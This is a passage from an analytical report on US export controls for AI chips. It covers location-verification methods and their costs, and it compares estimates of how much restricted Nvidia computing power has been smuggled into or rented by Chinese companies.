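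They also have to sample each customer separately. If one buyer in a hundred has sent everything to China, 60 checks spread over the whole country could easily miss it, although a single check at that buyer's site would be enough. Sixty checks at each of 200 customers come to 12,000. The estimate for testing dummies is that two engineers need a week for 29 servers, so they would need about eight years to fully test 12,000. Delay checks don't have this problem, since software can challenge every connected chip.

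Avellar and Grunewald suggest two cheaper forms of inspection. In a video walkthrough, an auditor tells the operator's staff where to point the camera and which server to open. The auditor changes these instructions without warning, because an operator could prepare a fake video in advance or generate one with AI. In a random return request, the owner has to send a particular chip to a US embassy within 24 to 48 hours, and officials check it and return it. But a flight from Hong Kong to Singapore takes about four hours, so the longer deadline might leave time to fetch one chip from China. A request for 60 chips at once would be much harder to meet from China, but it would also seriously disrupt an honest operator's work. To extract one chip from a 72-chip Blackwell rack, engineers would have to remove a whole tray of chips.

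| Method | Works before installation? | What it locates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay check | No | A connected chip, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres | Chips can stay silent |
| Shipment tracker | Yes | The box or case | Someone can remove it |
| Registry | Yes | Nothing by itself; it records a declared place and owner | False or missing entries |
| Random inspection | Yes | The chips in the sample | Staff time and the host's consent |
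| Random return request | Yes | One chosen chip | Time to bring the chip back |

### Cost, security and foreign customers

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster disputes that they are potentially infeasible. According to Newsroom America, he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that the method is feasible, because Nvidia is now telling customers to use it. The "untested" complaint is fairer, since no published trial has tested the system against a determined smuggler.

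Chipmakers also object to the timetable, because redesigning a chip can take two or three years. Transformer reports that James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, replies that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key. Google reportedly tracks the location of its own AI chips for security reasons, but it owns both the chips and the buildings, so it has no reason to falsify their location.

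Cost is a weak objection to location checks. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that popularised the idea, estimated that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that this estimate assumed several dozen landmark servers. It looks too low, because Transformer puts the cost of each landmark at $25,000 a year, and 40 of them would cost $1 million a year. Avellar and Grunewald estimate $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, plus less than $1 million for the chip software. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 45 H100 servers at Greg Lui's alleged price. Infobae reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found signals from the chip to be the cheapest of the bill's three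 options.

Customers may worry more about what the software reveals besides location. A delay measurement gives a rough distance and doesn't expose the data on the chip. But regular checks would show when a machine was on, and Fleet Intelligence also collects performance data that a cloud company might not want its supplier to see. A compulsory system could avoid most of this disclosure by sending officials only the chip's identity, the time and the delay. Owners would still have to trust that later updates wouldn't collect more.

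Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch would let someone disable the chip remotely. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that it "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". The clause it quotes only rules out reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that might "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, and doesn't stop a manufacturer from adding one. The reply is still sound on the main point, because signing a random number gives the landmark server no control over the chip. Any software that answers outside messages can contain mistakes, so independent engineers should examine this code before millions of chips run it.

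Foreign buyers might not read the clause so closely. If they regard American chips as surveillance equipment, some could choose Huawei instead, which would undermine Washington's aim of having the world's AI run on American hardware. This risk is probably modest while Nvidia's chips are well ahead and buyers are waiting to buy them, but it would grow if Chinese chips caught up. Buyers in Singapore or Malaysia also now stand to gain from the checks, because proving where their chips are should make it easier to get a licence.

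Chinese suspicion of location checks is harder to address. Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips in 2025, after American politicians had proposed tracking them. Nvidia responded that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors. The Chip Security Act makes no obvious exception for H200s that BIS has licensed for Chinese customers, so ByteDance could have to let a landmark server ping the chips in its Beijing data centre. The Chinese government might well forbid that. The United States would learn little from the result anyway, because a delay check can't distinguish ByteDance's building from a military institute across the city.

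## How much restricted computing power reaches Chinese companies

Nobody has a reliable count of the chips that have left their declared country, though location software may one day make one possible. The US government has not published an estimate. The public figures come from think tanks, journalists and customs records, and the most detailed one has an upper limit more than five times its lower limit.

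Most of these estimates are in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in this unit is its peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's. A B200 counts as about 2.5, while the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, counts as about 0.15. The unit is better suited to training models than to running them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes that the H20 has fast memory and is arguably better than the H100 at running finished models.

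### Three estimates of smuggling

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median estimate, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

The CNAS model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. It assumes roughly 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the two low figures gives about 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high ones gives 1.8 million. There is decent evidence for the number of sellers, since reporters had found 70 to 100 and interviewed some of them, but the number of chips per seller is mostly a guess.

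ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, took the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025. Its median estimate was initially 240,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro indictment, which prosecutors published later, led ChinaTalk to raise that by 30%, to 312,000.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, estimates the same quantity from both the Chinese and foreign ends of the trade. For the Chinese end, it adapts the CNAS model of sellers and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, which gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. For the foreign end, it adds up the cases in indictments and press reports, discounts them for false or exaggerated claims, and scales up the result to allow for unnoticed smuggling, which gives 530,000. The published median, which combines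 the two estimates, is 660,000.

| Estimate, in H100-equivalents | 2024 | 2025 | Both years | 90% range for the longest period covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as Epoch AI converts it | 103,000 | | | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both build on the CNAS work. ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips as an H100, although about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were A100s, which are much slower.

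### The cases behind Epoch AI's figure

The alleged cases in Epoch AI's list add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two of the cases account for 89% of the computing power.

Super Micro's sales to Company-1 contribute 141,000. Epoch AI starts from the full $2.5 billion that Company-1 spent on servers and assumes that between half and all of them reached China, citing the indictment's statement that most did. The only sum prosecutors have tied to deliveries in China is $510 million.

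Megaspeed contributes 111,000 to the estimate. Bloomberg counted 136,000 Nvidia chips among Megaspeed's imports, while Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it visited Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the other 50,000 as possibly diverted. Some of these chips could have been in storage or in transit, and Megaspeed denies diverting any, so the model includes the possibility that none went to China.

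A rough calculation shows how the method works. Suppose three-quarters of the Super Micro figure and half of the Megaspeed figure are right. With the smaller cases, that leaves about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also assumes that about 80% of what the reports claim is accurate, which brings the total to about 150,000. If investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is

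150,000 ÷ 0.25 = 600,000,

which is close to Epoch AI's median for this half of the model. If only the $510 million of Super Micro servers reached China and none of Megaspeed's chips did, the same calculation gives about 190,000.

The estimate depends most on the assumed detection rate. Epoch AI chose a median of 25%, influenced by estimates that the authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. The comparison is reasonable because catching one repeat offender often exposes years of earlier shipments, as it can with fraud. But chip smuggling is a new crime with few convictions, and nobody has measured its detection rate.

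### Customs records

Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on indictments. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The records would differ this way if smugglers declared a false destination when the goods left Malaysia, but the goods were recorded as servers when they entered China.

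The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 12,000 servers containing 97,000 chips at about $264,000 a server, the price in one Chinese customs record from 2025. Recording methods may explain part of the difference without any smuggling. Importing countries often record where goods were made, so a server built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong could count as Malaysian in China's figures and as an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's. The difference also can't be added to the other estimates, because it probably includes any chips missing from Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres.

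In another study, C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, counted only chips mentioned explicitly in trade data and in six months of government records. The group says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. No estimate comparable to Epoch AI's covers 2026 yet, so the evidence for this year is mainly prices, Chinese documents and market data.

### What $510 million buys

The $510 million in the Super Micro indictment would buy about 14,500 H100s at $281,000 a server, but some of the servers contained B200s, which deliver more computing power per dollar. If half the chips were B200s, as Epoch AI assumes, the servers held about 16,000 chips with the computing power of 29,000 H100s.

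Both amounts are small compared with the capacity of the largest American sites. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Colossus 2 therefore has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and the servers in the indictment would amount to between 1% and 2.5% of that. A developer may not use a whole data centre for one training run, but sites of this size can host the largest runs.

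The servers were more significant when they allegedly left for China. They would have equalled 7% to 14% of the computing power in the world's largest AI data centre, which had about 200,000 H100-equivalents in the spring of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a smuggler has to double deliveries just as fast to keep a Chinese customer from falling further behind the frontier.

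The comparison with Colossus 2 also understates what the chips can do. Based on DeepSeek's figures for training V3, 14,500 H100s could repeat the run in about eight days.

### Prices on the unofficial market

Smugglers charge for their costs and risks, so the gap between the unofficial price in China and the list price elsewhere roughly indicates how much enforcement hinders them. Epoch AI puts the usual resale price at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. One order worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price reportedly cost $103 million in China, and another worth $180 million reportedly cost $230 million.

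In the Financial Times article *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, Wu and Olcott (2025) examined dozens of sales contracts. They found that at least $1 billion of advanced Nvidia chips had been shipped to China in the three months after the US tightened its controls in the spring of 2025.

According to CNA's sources, the price of an eight-chip H200 server tripled to about $900,000 in the year to October 2026. That implies a price of roughly $300,000 a year earlier, only slightly more than an H100 server cost in California. In 2025, a Chinese buyer with the right contacts may therefore have paid only a small premium to get around the export controls.

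The same sources gave a price of about $3 million for a Blackwell server. Eight B300s cost roughly $320,000 at Epoch AI's assumed price of $40,000 each, so the server price would be more than nine times the lawful one. But a full rack of 72 Blackwell chips also costs about $3 million lawfully, so if the sellers meant racks, there was hardly any markup.

The H200 price tripled after a year of arrests, and smugglers may be charging more for the risk. But Chinese demand also grew, and Beijing held back licensed H200s that would have competed with smuggled ones. Prices show that chips became scarcer in China, but not how much American enforcement contributed. The number of chips sold at each price would help separate these causes, because enforcement reduces sales while growing demand increases them, but nobody publishes that number.

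### Tenders, loans and a rack in Shanghai

Selling restricted American chips isn't illegal in China, so buyers sometimes name them in public documents. Reuters reviewed more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, contracts and company filings, and found projects worth over 23 billion yuan (more than $3 billion) designed to use restricted Nvidia chips. AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, says the total includes buildings, power systems and plans that may never go ahead. Even if the developers spent all $3 billion on servers at $300,000 each, they would get only about 80,000 chips.

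Some of the projects are large. Mint's *Nvidia processors power Chinese AI data centre projects worth $3 billion* describes a proposal for 625 H200 servers in Inner Mongolia, which would hold 5,000 chips at eight per server. It also describes a centre in Gansu designed for about 3,072 Nvidia processors, though the documents don't establish that those chips arrived. A cluster that Wuxi's city government announced in March 2025 is operating, but it uses H800s. Nvidia could sell those to China until late 2023, so the cluster's owner may have bought them lawfully.

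The smaller purchases are better evidence of a breach. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reports, from procurement records, that Northwestern Polytechnical University bought two H200s in October 2026. The university has close ties to the Chinese armed forces and is on a US blacklist, and BIS's terms for licensed H200 sales exclude such buyers. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reports a similar problem at a government computing centre. Two chips add almost nothing to China's computing power, but the university apparently did not need to hide the order.

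The most detailed evidence comes from loan documents. Shanghai Shuoyao, a company active at a data centre in Shanghai, borrowed 96 million yuan from a local bank and offered a GB300 rack as collateral. The rack holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, which have always needed a licence to be shipped to China legally. According to *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report in the Straits Times, reporters entered the serial number from the filing into a public warranty database, which showed that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had built the rack. Gigabyte declined to say who had bought it.

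A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, listed 32 H200 servers and a server with Blackwell chips at the same site. In May 2025 it had received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia, described in the customs papers as "storage chassis". Each unit cost $264,108, which implies about 42 units. That price is far too high for an empty case, and the tariff code was the one for computing servers.

The site has ties to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former executive, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent the hardware there. The rack and the H200 servers together hold only 328 chips, if each server has eight, while local media describe the site as designed for as many as 800,000 servers. The documents prove that Nvidia's best chips reached Shanghai and that Chinese lenders were comfortable financing them, but they cover only hardware pledged for a loan, so they don't show how many more chips there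 are.

### Nvidia's market share: 34% or zero

In 2025 Jensen Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. The market research company IDC put it at 34% for the first half of 2026. Of the 2.008 million AI chips shipped in China in that period, 678,000 were Nvidia's and 572,000 were Huawei's (Baptista and Pan, *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*).

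Huang's figure of zero described Nvidia's ability to compete in China and sell its data-centre chips there directly. IDC's 34% was based on Nvidia chips that reached the market, and IDC didn't say which models it included or whether smuggled ones were among them. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't measure smuggling.

Most of the 678,000 chips supplied in six months were probably not smuggled. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 466,000 chips were smuggled in all of 2024 and 2025. Smugglers would have had to work at nearly five times their estimated 2025 pace to supply 678,000 in six months. Most of the chips were more likely weaker products sold lawfully, such as the graphics cards that US rules still allow. Licensed H200s probably don't account for most of them, since the head of BIS said in July that only a very small quantity had arrived.

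Nvidia's market share can also fall while smuggled chips make up more of its shipments. Its shipments fell by 44% from about 1.2 million chips a year earlier. If smugglers had brought in 140,000 chips in both periods and IDC had counted them, the smuggled part of Nvidia's shipments would have risen from 12% to 21%. Market share also counts a B300 and a modest graphics card as one chip each, although the B300 may do many times as much work.

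### Four ways to get computing power

Of these sources, only ChinaTalk estimates all four channels in the same unit. Its figures run to roughly the end of 2025.

| Channel | Median, in H100-equivalents | Range | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | How many A100s went to China before the first controls |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | How much smuggling nobody detected |
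| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Whether the chips perform as advertised |
| Remote access abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Which data centres serve Chinese customers |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

Chinese companies got restricted computing power from smuggled chips and rented ones. Together these supplied about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or half of the total, and rented chips made up about 70% of that 1.5 million. Most lawyers considered such rentals legal until November 2026. On these figures, perfect border inspection would have stopped less than a third of the restricted computing power that Chinese companies were using.

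The figure for remote access is the least reliable of the four. ChinaTalk added up known and suspected projects, mainly in Southeast Asia, and multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered ones. The largest uncertainty is how much of the cluster that the American company Oracle built in Johor serves ByteDance. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) uses a different method and finds that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could add more than 60% to China's AI computing power. This is similar to the ChinaTalk table, in which rented chips add 56% to the other three channels.

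The delay in communicating with distant data centres does not seem to prevent Chinese developers from using rented chips for large-scale training, though the newsletter ChinaTalk cites it as a reason to doubt that they can. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the building, and the developer's connection from China mainly carries instructions and results. Rules on sending Chinese users' data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle, as one ChinaTalk reader replied.

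### An estimate from demand

ChinaTalk tested the total with a separate calculation based on what China's AI models need. ChinaTalk's companion article adds the chips required to answer users' questions to a training cluster of about 128,000 H100-equivalents, and arrives at a minimum of 558,000. It then assumes that Chinese companies use only 20% of their total capacity on average, because some chips are idle, in transit or not yet connected. This gives

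558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million,

exactly the total from the other method. The match is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on the 20%. If Chinese companies used 40% of their capacity, the answer would be 1.4 million. Since AI chips are scarce and expensive in China, companies there have good reason to use them heavily. The demand calculation supports the minimum much better than it supports the total.

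### How Chinese are the Chinese-made chips?

Huawei's processors account for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents in the table, and some of them contain foreign silicon. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found processor dies made by TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung or SK Hynix. ChinaTalk's table includes 650,000 of these chips, which need 1.3 million dies. The more than two million TSMC dies that US officials described to the Center for Strategic and International Studies would have been enough for all of them. Some of the chips that the table counts as Chinese production may therefore contain dies obtained through the deception at TSMC that led BIS to write its 2025 rule.

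Huawei is using up its stock of foreign parts, so its 2026 output is a better guide to what China can make. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million chips with the power of 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output will provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips in the first half of the year, which fits Epoch AI's forecast only if production accelerates in the second half.

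Analysts disagree about what limits Huawei's chip production. SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, argued that SMIC, China's leading foundry, could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. But a finished processor also needs memory, and Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the bottleneck. Huawei designed its most common chip of 2026 around slower memory that Chinese factories make in large numbers. This supports Epoch AI's view, since Huawei would have little reason to use slower memory if it had enough HBM.

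Smugglers also bring high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into China, and a memory stack is much smaller than a server. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled HBM will go into about 80,000 of Huawei's newest chips in 2026, not counting the stocks that Huawei smuggled in earlier. Estimates of smuggled AI chips leave out this memory.

### China and the United States

The lawful, smuggled and Chinese-made chips physically in China add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. The world total was about 20 million, so China had about 9%. Using customs records and production data, Epoch AI similarly finds that about 10% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 went to China, including Chinese-made chips, and 72% to the United States.

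This ratio is based on where chips are located, not on which companies own or use them. American companies own many chips abroad, and Chinese customers rent some of the chips in America. If the rented capacity is counted as Chinese, China's share rises to about 14%.

OpenAI's data centres have about 1.7 million H100-equivalents of computing power, according to Epoch AI, which is nearly as much as all the chips in China. Smuggling can't easily close the gap between American and Chinese computing power. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is 660,000 H100-equivalents. If all of it were in one place, it would equal a little over half of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre.

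Smuggled chips make up about 3% of world supply, by Epoch AI's median estimate, but the same chips would make up about a third of the computing power in China. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is roughly right as a share of world supply, but export controls are meant to limit China's supply.

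If the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong exist and Beijing lets them in, they will add nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI thinks smugglers delivered in two years. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. A change in licensing policy could therefore affect China's supply of computing power more than any likely change in smuggling.

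### Do the controls limit Chinese developers?

The controls appear to limit how much computing power Chinese companies get, because smuggling supplies far less than they would probably buy legally without the controls. Huang has described China as a $50 billion market for AI chips. If Chinese companies spent half of that on B300s at $40,000 each, they would get about 625,000 chips, or roughly 1.6 million H100-equivalents, in a year. That is more than three times what Epoch AI thinks they obtained from smugglers in 2025. Huang wanted to sell these chips, so he had a reason to overstate the market, but it would have to be far smaller than he said for smuggling to replace legal sales.

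It's also hard to build a cluster of 100,000 chips from smuggled hardware, because Nvidia refuses to service diverted systems and smugglers often deliver in small lots. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time.

Judging by Huawei's Horinger site, using Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's takes about three times as much electricity for the same computing power on paper. The site draws 170 megawatts for its 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), or about 2.1 kilowatts each. Nvidia's B300 server draws about 14 kilowatts for roughly 20 H100-equivalents, or 0.7 kilowatts each. Epoch AI also estimates that Nvidia's B300 gives 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar as Huawei's best chip. The two chips are about equal in memory bandwidth per dollar, however, so Huawei's disadvantage is smaller when a company runs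 finished models.

Chinese developers themselves complain of shortages. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, which draws on visits to Moonshot AI and other leading Chinese companies, concludes that a lack of computing power is holding them back. Such statements deserve some caution, because developers have reasons to misstate how much computing power they have. As Allen told Congress in 2025, a company that trained a model on smuggled H100s would be confessing to a violation of US law if it said so. A company that hopes for looser controls or for help from its own government also benefits from describing a shortage.

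Claims of success with Chinese hardware need the same caution. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. If the chips were as fast as Huawei's 910C, the cluster had the computing power of about 38,000 H100s, or 3% of Colossus 2's. If the claim is true, it shows that China can train large models on its own chips, but at a fraction of the scale available in America.

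The opposing case is that determined buyers get the chips they need. Nvidia began shipping Blackwell chips in quantity around the start of 2025. Prosecutors allege that B200s were on their way to China by April, and Wu and Olcott found that they were the most sought-after chip on the unofficial market by July. A delay of a few months is a small handicap. Chinese companies that needed large clusters could also rent them in Malaysia. ChinaTalk estimates that China needs 128,000 H100-equivalents for training, which is fewer than the 141,000 that Epoch AI attributes to Super Micro's sales to Company-1 alone.

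Some of the shortage has causes other than US law. The Chinese government blocked or delayed purchases of the H20 and H200 after the US government had agreed to allow them. Chinese developers also have less money. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Even without controls, Chinese developers would probably have less computing power than their American rivals.

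Chinese buyers pay three times the usual price for an H200 server, which shows a shortage of chips rather than of money. The evidence best fits controls that limit how many chips Chinese companies can get and raise the price, but don't keep any particular chip out of reach. A laboratory that needs a few thousand Blackwells can get them by paying more, but the rules have so far been a real barrier to one that wants a million. Beijing's own policy is part of that barrier.

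Much of this effect comes from the rules themselves rather than from catching people who break them. Nvidia, Dell and the large cloud companies won't openly ship B300s to Shanghai, even if BIS has too few officers in Malaysia. Prosecutions affect the violations that the rules alone don't prevent, and their effect is much harder to measure.

### Why seizures can't settle the question

Seizures can rise because officials catch a larger share of smuggled chips or because smugglers try to move more of them. Suppose officials seize 2,000 chips in one year and 4,000 in the next. If smugglers tried to move 100,000 chips each year, the share caught doubled from 2% to 4%. If they tried to move 200,000 in the second year, the share stayed at 2% and twice as many chips got through.

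A fall in seizures is just as ambiguous. It could mean that the threat of prison has discouraged smugglers, that they have found better routes, or that their customers now rent chips abroad. Cases also become public long after the shipments, so the arrests of 2026 mostly reflect the market of 2024 and 2025.

Random checks would give better evidence because they wouldn't depend on tips. If officials picked 300 chips at random from a register of exports to Southeast Asia and couldn't find 15 of them, they could estimate that about 5% of the registered chips were missing, give or take 2.5 percentage points. Epoch AI could then use a measured detection rate in place of the one it borrowed.
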